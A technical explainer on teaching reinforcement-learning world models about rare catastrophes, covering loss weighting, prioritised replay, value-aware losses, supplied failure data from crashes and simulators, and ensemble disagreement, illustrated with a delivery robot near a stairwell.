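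The robot still correctly goes round, but the same weight would make other decisions worse. If the true probability of a fall were 0.0001, the shortcut would be worth +0.80, but its value under the weighted model would be about −19. At w = 100, the robot avoids any shortcut with a fall probability above about 1 in 200,000.

Dividing the learned odds by w restores the true probability. The learned odds are 0.091/0.909, or 0.1, and a hundredth of that is 0.001. In a categorical model, the builder can subtract ln w from the log-odds of a fall before sampling. The weight still strengthens the training signal, because understating the odds a hundredfold adds about 0.32 nats to the loss per unit of weight, compared with 0.0036 nats per crossing without the weight. A diffusion model doesn't provide the probability directly, but the builder can count each generated fall as 1/w of a fall when averaging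 returns.

Weighting situations instead of outcomes avoids distorting the learned probabilities. Suppose the robot can sense water, and half of its wet crossings end in a fall. If the builder weights only the falls by 100, the model learns a 99 per cent chance of falling on a wet floor. If the builder weights all wet crossings by 100, safe ones included, the learned chance stays at 50 per cent. If 1 crossing in 500 is wet, this raises the share of training weight on wet floors from 0.2 per cent to about 17 per cent. But the model must be able to detect whatever the weight depends on. If its latent state omits the water, the model learns a fall probability of about 8.3 per cent for every floor.

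### Why three falls remain three

Giving rare transitions more weight adds no information. Suppose a log contains three falls in 3,000 crossings. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0002 to 0.003, which includes the break-even rate of 0.0005, so we can't tell from the log which route is better. Weighting the falls by 100 and then correcting the odds gives the same estimate and interval. The network also trains on the same three falls far more often, so it can more easily memorise incidental details, such as the light on one afternoon.

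Large weights also make the rest of the log less useful. The effective sample size,

(Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ²,

is roughly the number of equally weighted crossings that would give an equally precise average. For this log, before any correction of the odds:

| Weight on each fall | Learned fall probability | Apparent value of the shortcut | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −1.001 | 3,000 |
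| 10 | 0.0099 | −18.8 | 2,779 |
| 100 | 0.091 | −181 | 329 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | −1,000 | 12 |

At a weight of 1,000, three crossings carry half of the total weight, so one unusual fall can change the model a great deal.

### Weighting by frequency or surprise

The most direct method is to weight each event by its rarity. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) scaled the world model's loss for each class of event by the inverse square root of its frequency. The rare events were games that the agent won early in training. For a one-in-a-thousand fall, this rule gives a weight of about 32 and a learned probability of 0.031. The builder can easily correct the learned odds because the weights are known exactly. But frequency weights need labels, and they give a cat on the landing as much weight as a fall if the two are equally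 rare.

Prioritised replay needs no event labels, because it samples stored transitions according to the size of their error. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) used it because the risk costs in its driving data were usually near zero, with occasional spikes that uniform sampling underrepresented. It drew transition i with probability

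Pᵢ = pᵢ^α/Σⱼ pⱼ^α,

where the priority pᵢ depends on errors in predicted value and α sets the strength of the effect. It then multiplied each loss by 1/(NPᵢ)^β, where N is the number of stored transitions and β rises towards 1 during training.

That study trained value functions, but the formulas also apply to a dynamics model. At β = 1, the expected loss is the same as under uniform sampling, up to a constant factor. This removes the bias, but also the extra weight on predicting falls. The remaining benefit is steadier training, because frequent small updates replace rare large ones. Correcting the odds after training keeps the extra weight on predicting falls.

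Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, designed a priority for world models:

pᵢ = cβ^vᵢ + (|Lᵢ| + ε)^α.

Here vᵢ is the number of times training has already used the transition, and Lᵢ is the world model's loss on it. The count term favours new data, and the surprise term favours data the model predicts poorly. In Crafter, a survival game with a long chain of achievements, DreamerV3 scored 19.4 with this priority, 17.0 with a priority based on value error and 14.5 with uniform replay. The surprise term alone gave 17.3 and the count term alone 16.2. Across 20 standard control tasks, the average return hardly changed. Returns fell on some swing-up tasks, including one with sparse rewards, so the method does not reliably help when the important signal is rare.

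Surprise is also a poor measure of what the model still has to learn. Even a correct model has a loss of 6.9 nats on every fall, compared with 0.001 nats on a safe crossing. If nothing else contributed to the loss, the surprise term with Kauvar and colleagues' settings would keep oversampling falls until the model assigned them a probability of about 0.025. Their published algorithm has no importance weights to correct this. With camera images, the oversampling can almost disappear. If every frame already has a loss of 100 nats, the fall's extra 6.9 nats raise its priority by only about 5 per cent, and sampling mostly favours frames that are hard to reconstruct.

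Random noise causes a similar problem, because the model's loss on it never disappears. Kauvar and colleagues tested a walking task with a random background image at every step, and their method did as well as uniform replay. But noise in every frame raises all priorities about equally. A television flickering in one room would be a harder test, since it would raise the priority of only the transitions in that room.

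In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find trajectories that a video model of Minecraft predicted badly, then fine-tuned the model on an even mix of these trajectories and human play. When the penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy was weak, the search policy learned to swing the camera around at roughly twice the speed seen in stable runs. This produced large errors but taught the model little about useful interaction. A stronger penalty prevented this behavior.

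PROWL's priority score also includes the latest change in a trajectory's error, so trajectories that the model has learned lose priority. Trajectories that are unpredictable because of noise never improve, so they keep their high scores. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) proposes prioritizing by uncertainty instead, which should help if the estimate separates epistemic uncertainty from noise.

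### Objective mismatch

Frequency and surprise both ignore how the planner will use a prediction. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, described the underlying problem. Model training maximises

Σᵢ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ),

while the controller maximises expected reward. Nothing in the first objective depends on the reward, so a gain in likelihood need not improve the controller.

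Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. On expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, but on data covering the whole state space there was no clear trend. They then altered only the last layer of one cart-pole model, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to make the controller perform worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Likelihood therefore does not always reveal an important error, though an error found by deliberate search may be rare in ordinary training. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless reports that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of actions.

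Lambert and colleagues' first remedy gave each transition a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the optimal trajectory. This helped with small datasets, but results varied more with larger ones. The method also requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance, and performance declined when the training data lay too close to that trajectory.

For the delivery robot, this weighting could be dangerous. The optimal trajectory is the long way round, so crossings of the shortcut would get almost no weight, and the model could lose the information that shows why the long way is optimal. Weighting by the states that the current policy visits has the same weakness. Once the policy avoids the stairs, training puts little weight on predicting what happens there, and a later planner may try them again. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental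 Change* (2025) describes a bias towards the current policy's data as tolerable for a single unchanging task, but a serious problem when the environment changes.

### Value-aware losses

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed scoring a model by the effect of its errors on value. If P is the real transition distribution, P̂ is the model's and 𝒱 is a set of possible value functions, the loss is

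E₍ₛ,ₐ₎ [ max over V in 𝒱 of ( Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) )² ].

The expectation is over states and actions in the data. For the stairwell, let V be 1 after a safe crossing and −2,000 after a fall. If the true probability of a fall is p and the model predicts q, the error adds (2,001 × (p − q))² to the loss. Predicting 0.00001 when the true probability is 0.001 adds about 3.9, while blurring the wallpaper adds nothing. This loss is smallest when q equals p, which is not the case for a loss that gives falls extra weight. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such losses are most useful when the model is too small to represent the whole environment.

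The effect of minimising the value-aware loss depends heavily on the choice of 𝒱. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) showed that if 𝒱 contains every function whose slope stays below a fixed limit, minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that with a smaller set the distance is only an upper bound on the loss, and that the measure of distance between states should reflect value.

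In the stairwell example, suppose that a fall has probability 0.001 and lowers the robot by one metre. A model that omits the fall has a Wasserstein error of 0.001 × 1 metre, or one millimetre. A model that places every safe crossing one millimetre too low has the same error. The loss distinguishes the two models only if the builder measures distance by its effect on value.

Another difficulty, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, is that the value function is unknown while the model is still learning. IterVAML, a later version of the method, uses the current estimate. If that estimate assigns the same value to a fallen robot as to an upright one, a model that omits falls has zero loss. Its rollouts then contain no falls that could correct the estimate. A likelihood loss still provides a weak signal in this case. One repair is to keep the likelihood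 loss and add to 𝒱 a hand-written function that is −2,000 for a fallen robot and 0 otherwise.

Like MuZero's loss, the value-aware loss favours a model without falls if training compares single samples from the model and the real environment. Weighting the falls does not cure this. The expected loss is proportional to

p + q(1 − 2p).

Here p is the share of falls in the weighted data. The loss is smallest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. Giving falls a weight of 100 raises p only to 0.09, so the minimum stays at q = 0. Above a weight of 999, p exceeds one half and the minimum jumps to q = 1. The variance correction by Voelcker and colleagues moves the minimum to q = p.

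### Preparing the model for the worst policy

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026), the weight depends on the policies that a model could mislead, including ones that the agent does not currently follow. The objective is

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real environment, M̂ the model and V_π the value of policy π. If M̂ omits the fall, the policy "take the shortcut" has a value gap of 2.001. This gap counts even if the current policy never goes near the stairs, so the model keeps its incentive to remember them.

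Searching all policies takes a lot of computation. Dann and colleagues therefore define a second reinforcement-learning problem with the same states, actions and real dynamics, but with the model's one-step Wasserstein error as the reward. They prove that the largest value gap is at most a constant times the best return in this problem. A policy trained on this reward learns to reach the states where the model is least accurate, and the model then trains on data from those states. Because the reward compares whole distributions, it is zero for a correctly modelled coin toss, whereas a surprise-based method would keep giving the toss high priority. But if the distance between states ignores value, a one-millimetre error still gets a small reward even when it changes the value a lot.

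In five simulated control environments, the initial training data underrepresented sensitive regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. The method reduced prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a maximum-likelihood model. For the pendulum, the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The method could also collect new data from the sensitive regions, while the maximum-likelihood model used only the initial data, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the loss function.

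Another experiment gave each method a million real steps and then trained a new policy only inside each learned simulator. Policies trained in Dann and colleagues' simulators were close to optimal on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three. Each method collected its own data this time, and the methods differed in both data collection and loss, so the results don't separate the effects of the two. None of the tasks tested a chance event as rare as the fall.

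A further test, on a simulated hopping robot, also supports caution about large weights. The error in the important regions was 0.077 ± 0.006 with weights capped at 3, 0.119 ± 0.016 with a cap of 10, and 0.140 ± 0.006 with maximum likelihood. Raising the cap from 3 to 10 lost about two thirds of the improvement over maximum likelihood, though the best cap will differ between problems.

Seeking out the model's worst errors is safe in a physics simulator, but at a real stairwell it could send the robot over the edge. A builder who has only a log with a few falls in it can more safely start by weighting all crossings in recognisably risky situations by a modest factor, perhaps 3 to 10. The builder should then compare the result with the unweighted model on unweighted held-out data.

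## Teaching a model about catastrophes the agent must never experience

Weighting cannot help if the log contains no falls. A reinforcement learning agent would normally collect examples by trial and error, but the first fall down the stairs might destroy a robot.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and in effect try every behaviour. They study a problem without that assumption. In round t, the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ and avoids catastrophe with probability μₜ(sₜ, aₜ). Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over T rounds is the product

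μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

Even a small risk per round adds up over a long run. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent's own uneventful experience is not enough, so it has to learn about the catastrophe from another source.

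### Other drivers' accidents

Dashcams have recorded thousands of car crashes, yet the datasets behind most driving world models contain almost none. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that models trained on these datasets learn that dangerous moments resolve themselves. The drivers who record the data resolve most conflicts in time, so when a dangerous moment appears in a log, it nearly always ends safely.

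The team tested this on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Each model received one image from about half a second before the impact and the path the car actually took, and generated a short video. Reviewers who didn't know which model had produced each video judged whether it showed a collision. Two earlier driving models, Vista and GEM, rarely showed a collision. In many of their videos, the car left the path it was supposed to follow, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In one Vista video, a van vanished.

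The team's "neutral world model" is a video diffusion model trained on 7,700 clips of routine driving from the nuScenes dataset and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show a crash. The loss gives extra weight to the parts of each image that contain other road users.

| Share of generated videos with a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
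| Crash scenes, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Crash-free clips from the accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Routine driving from nuScenes | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

The second row is an important check because a model could otherwise score well by predicting a crash whenever the footage looks like MM-AU. But the 8 per cent comes from 4 of 50 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 19 per cent. Even a false-collision rate of 1 per cent may be too high for everyday use. If one clip in 10,000 really led to a crash, fewer than 1 in 100 predicted collisions would be real at that rate.

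The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the three models differ in other ways. The path given to each model continues past the impact, so a sudden stop in the path could indicate a crash. Only the neutral world model had thousands of crash clips from which to learn that connection.

A test with a real van avoids this problem. A pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed in front of the van in six trials, and each model predicted the result of braking and of driving on. The same reward formula scored both predictions. Once the dummy had entered the van's path, the neutral world model led to braking at all 30 decision points, compared with 9 for Vista. Before the crossing, the neutral model led to unnecessary braking at 3 of 30 points, and Vista at none. The neutral model took 23 seconds to generate each short video, which is far too slow to control a moving car.

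Using other people's accidents assumes that they resemble those the agent might have and that the recordings show what the drivers did. Dashcam videos do not record steering or braking, so the team had to estimate each car's path from the images. For delivery robots, there is no comparable archive of falls down stairs.

### Crashes in a physics simulator

A simulator can record the exact actions that lead to a crash without anyone getting hurt. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA to about 4 million clips of real driving. The simulated clips came from two kinds of driver, a competent one and one that chose its steering and speed at random. The random driver produced the dangerous behaviour that human logs lack.

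The simulated clips improved predictions of real driving, although they made up only about 2 per cent of the data. On the Waymo dataset, which was not in the training data, the average gap between the requested path and the path in the video was 0.86 with the simulated clips, 1.18 without them, and 0.58 for the real videos. Those paths came from competent drivers. For dangerous paths, Yang and colleagues asked people to compare videos, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path.

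They also used the model to choose between two driving policies in 300 scenes where one succeeded and the other failed. A second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other infractions, rated each generated video. These choices scored 74.1 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, compared with 69.7 when the world model had no simulated training data and 94.2 for perfect choices. Choosing by a reward derived from Vista scored 59.2, which was worse than the 66.8 from averaging the two policies without a world model.

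None of these tests measured how often ReSim predicts a crash when one should happen. Random steering mainly teaches the model about the car's own mistakes, so someone has to program other hazards, such as a pedestrian running into the road.

Simulators can also get the frequency of combined conditions badly wrong. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating the Unseen* that simulators almost always randomise physical parameters independently. Suppose that it rains 1 per cent of the time, that poor grip, late braking and poor visibility each occur independently half of the time in rain, and that none of them occurs in dry weather. All three then coincide with probability 0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125. Each has an overall rate of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a simulator that draws them independently at that rate produces the combination with probability 0.005³, which is 10,000 times too low.

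### Altering a successful action and running it

Simulated crashes add variety, but a model also needs to learn which action made the difference. Suppose that the delivery robot has always crossed a wet floor slowly and safely. A model that ignores speed fits this log as well as one that uses it. In general, if every recorded action follows a rule a = π(x), where x is the situation, then for any predictor f(x, a) there is another predictor,

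h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which ignores the action and has exactly the same loss on the data.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models Dream of Success* and show how pairs of actions help. If the data also include a fast crossing from the same starting point that ends in a fall, a predictor that ignores speed must give both crossings the same probability of success. Its best choice is one half, which gives a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 nats, per pair. A predictor that uses speed can bring this loss close to zero. The proof doesn't show that a real network will ignore the action without the fast crossing, because the network may still learn something from related situations.

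The CureWM method starts from successful robot demonstrations and alters the actions from some point on, at several levels of severity, for example by weakening the grip, releasing an object early or tilting the wrist. A simulator or a real robot then executes each altered sequence, and the recorded outcome becomes training data. Execution matters because many altered sequences still succeed, as did 580 of the 822 altered replays in the main training set.

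The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and a released model that predicts a value for each action sequence. Xu and colleagues define optimism as the share of failing sequences whose predicted value is above 0.5. On 484 failures kept out of the altered training data, optimism was 80 per cent after further training on the official data alone and averaged 38 per cent over four CureWM training runs. The table compares the official-data model with the main CureWM run, which had the lowest optimism of the four. That run's altered replays came only from the Goal tasks.

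| Tasks | Optimism | AUC | Successes predicted to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99% → 99% |

LIBERO-10 shows why optimism alone is a poor measure. Both models have very low optimism there because they give nearly every sequence a low value, including the successful ones. They distinguish success from failure at close to chance level.

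The increase in false alarms on the Goal tasks came mostly from tilting the wrist. For that alteration, the share of successes that the model predicted to fail rose from 35 to 68 per cent. The model seems to have partly learned that a tilted wrist means failure. Correct labels limit this kind of error. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered replay as a failure, optimism on the training failures fell even further, but the model became much worse at separating held-out successes from failures.

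Xu and colleagues also collected failures by running the policy itself, and obtained 238 from 8,000 simulated episodes. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 failures from altered replays, keeping the number of failures per task, the successful replays and the number of training steps the same. The average value of successful sequences exceeded that of failing ones by 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. But the test used the same types of altered replays that the second model was trained on, which favours that model, so the gap could be much smaller on new failures of the policy itself.

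In a test with a real robot arm picking up a cup, a video model trained only on successes was given actions that failed. Its predicted endings looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 cases. With CureWM, this fell to 10 of 30. Better predictions did not always lead to better actions. In one set of simulated kitchen tasks, where the trained network also controlled the robot, the number of successful drawer openings fell from 28 in 30 attempts to 17. It rose to 20 when the network no longer learned to reproduce the failed actions.

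*ProWorld*, by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to a world model that evaluates robot policies. The team shifted the arm's path in simulated replays so that the gripper missed the object, and these failures made up 10 per cent of the final training mixture. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between success rates in the model and on real robots rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the model overestimated weak policies less. For a policy that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on real robots, the model's success rate on the fitted line fell from about 34 to 27 per cent.

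*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also alters successful actions but does not execute them. Instead, a model generates several videos for each altered action and is trained using two scores that reward following the action and obeying physics. This is useful if executing the action would break the robot. However, a grasp that barely holds and one that slips can both look physically plausible, so these scores cannot establish which would happen.

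### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than accidents and can be recorded without a simulator. SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, recorded thousands of near-crashes but far fewer crashes. Li and colleagues therefore propose adding near misses to the training data of crash predictors, choosing scenes in which a model's estimated crash probability exceeds a threshold. This method misses dangerous scenes that the model rates as safe.

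Turning near misses into a crash rate is harder. A common measure is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Li and colleagues report no agreed threshold for danger between about 1 and 2.5 seconds, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds that end safely. They consider such measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

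Suppose one of the delivery robot's wheels came within 5 centimetres of the edge in 30 of 6,000 crossings. If one in five such approaches would normally end in a fall, the fall rate is 0.001 per crossing and the robot should go round. If only one in 30 would, the rate is about 0.00017 and the shortcut is better. The log doesn't show which fraction is right, because none of the 30 approaches ended in a fall.

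Near misses can make a model more optimistic because they are dangerous moments that ended safely. To avoid this, a builder can reproduce each near miss in a simulator and change one thing, such as braking half a second later. The simulation then starts from a realistic situation and can produce the catastrophe missing from the real data.

### Human intervention and advice

A human supervisor can turn a catastrophe into a near miss by intervening in time, for example by catching a robot as it starts to slide. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of supervision in *Trial without Error*. A person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect, and a classifier then learned to make the same decisions. The method prevented all simple catastrophes but only reduced the number of more complex ones. Harder environments would require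 an infeasible amount of human labour.

If the log records only the robot's motion during an intervention, a world model learns that a robot sliding towards the stairs stops by itself. To avoid this, the builder can label the intervention as a hazard and exclude the rescue from the training data for the robot's own dynamics. The label records the supervisor's judgement, because nobody saw what would have happened without the intervention, so an overcautious supervisor will make the stairs look more dangerous than they are.

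The agent can instead get advice before it acts. Plaut and colleagues' negative result has a positive counterpart. If the agent could learn the mentor's policy in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are recoverable, it can also learn that policy safely by asking for help. As the number of rounds T grows, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its regret approach zero. Regret is how much worse the agent is than the mentor at avoiding catastrophe.

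*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why this standard is stricter than usual. Learning theory normally allows total regret to keep growing as long as the average per round shrinks. An extra risk of 1/√T per round would meet that condition, but with T = 10,000 it is 0.01 per round, which leaves almost no chance of reaching the end. The total over the run must therefore approach zero as T grows. The paper also considers a version that adds up irreversible damage, which suits a robot that wears down gradually better than one that a single fall would break.

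The guarantee depends on how good the mentor is. If the mentor does not know about a loose stair rail, the agent can match the mentor perfectly and still fall. The mentor also supplies actions without outcomes, so an agent that has learned to go round the stairs may still have a world model that predicts they are safe. A new planner that relies on this model could choose the stairs.

### Hand-written constraints

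Sometimes a builder can state the hazard as a rule, such as "never drive within 30 centimetres of an open edge", which needs no accident data. In Aguilar Martín's experiment, stating the missing tiebreak worked where examples had failed.

A rule can still fail if the system applies it only to predicted states. In the van test, the reward formula penalised collisions and was the same for both models, but Vista's predictions still often favoured driving on. In one example the team examined closely, the predicted dummy stayed at a constant distance from the van, so the collision never appeared. A rule about the stairs should therefore use current sensor readings or a map wherever possible, and block the action before it starts.

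Even then, the rule works only if the sensors detect the edge. It also gives no probability, so it cannot help a robot choose between two risky routes when it has to pass the stairs. If the builder makes the rule broad enough to cover every doubtful case, the robot may be unable to do its job.

### What supplied failures leave uncertain

It is still unclear how well supplied failures transfer to real accidents. ReSim's simulated clips improved predictions of real driving, but mostly on measures that do not involve a crash. CureWM worked on a real arm when its training failures came from the same task, but training on failures with the cup did not clearly improve predictions when the arm picked up a cube. Transfer is uncertain even between two objects on one arm, so a builder should not assume that training on a simulated staircase will prepare a robot for a real one.

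The frequency of supplied failures is also artificial. Crash clips made up 41 per cent of the neutral world model's training samples, after the team repeated clips of turns to balance the driving directions. This can distort predictions when it is unclear whether a crash is imminent, but matters little when it is obvious. As with weighted falls, dividing the learned odds by the factor of overrepresentation would correct this, but nobody knows that factor when the crashes and the routine driving come from different collections. The neutral world model's three unnecessary stops fit this explanation, because they all came at the last decision point before the dummy moved, where the situation was most ambiguous, though three errors are weak evidence.

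Hazards that nobody thought to include are harder still. Xu and colleagues approximated this problem by leaving one type of alteration out of training and then testing the model on it. When they left out early releases in two training runs, the model's optimism about them still fell from 52 to 23 per cent in one group of tests. In the same group, optimism about tilted wrists rose from 58 to 70 per cent when those were left out. Each result rests on only about 30 failures, but together they suggest that learning about one hazard can help with another, have no effect or make matters worse.

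A builder can repeat this test by withholding each hazard on the list in turn. The results will probably overstate performance on unlisted hazards, because somebody had already thought of each withheld hazard.

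## Using ensemble disagreement to flag hazards

Builders cannot simulate or write rules against hazards nobody has thought of, but they can try to detect when the model's predictions are unreliable, so that the robot stops or takes a detour. The usual signal is ensemble disagreement, the spread between the predictions of several separately trained models. It can flag a hazard in an unfamiliar place, but not an outcome that is missing from thousands of training examples of a familiar situation.

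### Training and sampling a probabilistic ensemble

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced the standard method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). PETS trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and training maximises the likelihood of the recorded next states. The networks differ because they start from different random weights and may train on different samples of the data.

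To choose an action, an evolutionary search proposes action sequences and the model scores each one. As *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains, the program sends a set of particles, each a sampled future, through the ensemble. At every step, a member predicts a distribution over the particle's next state, and the program samples from it. In the version that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses, each particle keeps one randomly assigned member for the whole rollout. If one member has learned that wet floors are slippery and another has not, their particles can move further apart at every step.

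PETS matched the final performance of leading model-free methods on several benchmark tasks. On a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times fewer samples than one of these methods and 125 times fewer than another. Both results are evidence about average reward. PETS averages the rewards of its particles, so anyone who wants a hazard warning has to calculate the ensemble's disagreement separately.

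Suppose M members predict means μₘ and variances σₘ² for the same quantity. If the program picks a member at random and samples from it, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term, the average of the members' own variances, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance of their means, estimates epistemic uncertainty. More data should shrink the second term but not the first.

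### Which falls cause disagreement

The same split works for a yes-or-no event. If a member predicts a fall with probability q, its prediction has mean q and variance q(1 − q). The next table shows the split for five members in three situations at the stairwell, with invented predictions for the wet floor.

| Situation | Fall probability from each member | Average variance (aleatoric) | Variance of means (epistemic) |
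|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, many recorded falls | 0.001 from all five | 0.001 | 0 |
| Wet floor, almost no data | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Familiar floor, no recorded falls | 0 from all five | 0 | 0 |

On the dry floor, the ensemble members agree and their predictions are correct. The planner has to detect the danger from its predicted probability, because disagreement indicates what the ensemble has not learned, and it has learned this danger. This may be why disagreement did not flag obstacles in the CARLA study by Kwon and colleagues, whose model had been trained on driving among obstacles.

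The data hardly constrain predictions on the wet floor, so the ensemble members can extrapolate differently. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which the variance between members' predictions stays above zero outside the training data. Its method averages this variance over all outputs, including the reward, so disagreement about a penalty also raises the average. But separately trained members can still make the same mistake. If a film of water barely changes the camera image, all five may treat the wet floor as dry.

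The familiar floor with no recorded falls is the dangerous case. All five members trained on the same uneventful crossings, so they all wrongly predict a fall probability of zero. The theoretical result does not help because these states and actions are in the training data, and additional members would make the same prediction.

### What resampling can and cannot add

Bootstrap resampling makes the members differ where the data are thin. Each member trains on N crossings drawn at random, with replacement, from the N in the log, so some crossings appear several times and others not at all. A fall that the log records once enters a given resample with probability

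1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ,

which is about 0.63 for large N. All five members therefore miss it with probability 0.37⁵, or about 0.7 per cent.

| Falls in the log | Chance that one member sees none | Chance that all five see none | Chance that some see a fall and others don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 89% |
| 3 | 5% | Below 0.0001% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.2% | Practically zero | 1% |

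Resampling is most useful when the log contains one fall, because the ensemble members then usually disagree about the fall rate, which is in fact very uncertain. Resampling has no effect when the log contains no falls.

Ensemble members can disagree about a hazard while predicting nearly the same average state. Suppose the log has 1,000 crossings, and the fall appears once in the training data of three of the five members. Those three predict a fall probability of 0.001 and the other two predict zero. The standard deviation of the predicted average height is only 0.0005. But the first three predict a value of −1.001 for the shortcut and the other two predict +1, a standard deviation of 0.98. A builder should therefore measure disagreement in value or hazard probability as well as in the predicted state.

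*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues) compared ensembles with and without resampling on a simulated driving task, and left resampling out because the cars performed about equally well. Increasing the ensemble from three members to five helped, but going beyond five added little. Random starting weights and training order may provide enough variety to recognise unfamiliar states, but driving performance is weak evidence that they provide enough to flag a fall that the log records only once. Without resampling, every member trains on that fall, and if the log contains 1,000 crossings, all five may estimate a probability near 0.001. Their agreement would hide the uncertainty in that estimate, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.00003 to 0.006.

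Ensemble members that share a trunk, such as the recurrent network in the walking-robot ensemble Singh tested, can differ even less. If the trunk discards information about water on the floor, every member receives the same input for wet and dry floors, so each makes the same prediction for both.

### When disagreement fades during a rollout

Training a policy in imagination requires a hazard signal that works many steps into a rollout, where no camera image corrects the latent state. *Biased Dreams* (Berger et al.) tests whether ensemble disagreement still tracks the model's error that far into a rollout.

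They trained Dreamer on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah-like runner, a hopper and a walker. They ran each task with five random seeds, for a million environment steps per run, and tested RSSMs with Gaussian and with categorical latent states. They also trained a separate ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state. They measured disagreement as the divergence between the five predicted distributions.

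For each task and seed, Berger and colleagues labeled the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state, for a total of 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar rollouts per task. They added a decoder to translate the latent states into body positions. The error was the distance between these positions and the ones the physics simulator produced from the same start and actions.

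In free-running rollouts, error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low and steady. From unfamiliar starts, it began high and quickly dropped to the familiar level while the error kept growing. When new observations updated the state before each one-step prediction, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and the initially large error from unfamiliar starts shrank.

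The free-running rollouts also systematically overestimated rewards, while the predictions that used new observations were accurate. Berger and colleagues compared predicted rewards with the simulator's rewards for the same actions, using 1,000 random starts for each of the five seeds.

The proposed explanation is that an RSSM pulls rollouts towards latent regions that are common in its training data. The ensemble agrees in those regions because it was trained on many examples from them, even though the simulated body is actually in a different state. A trained agent's common states also tend to earn high rewards, which would explain the optimistic reward predictions.

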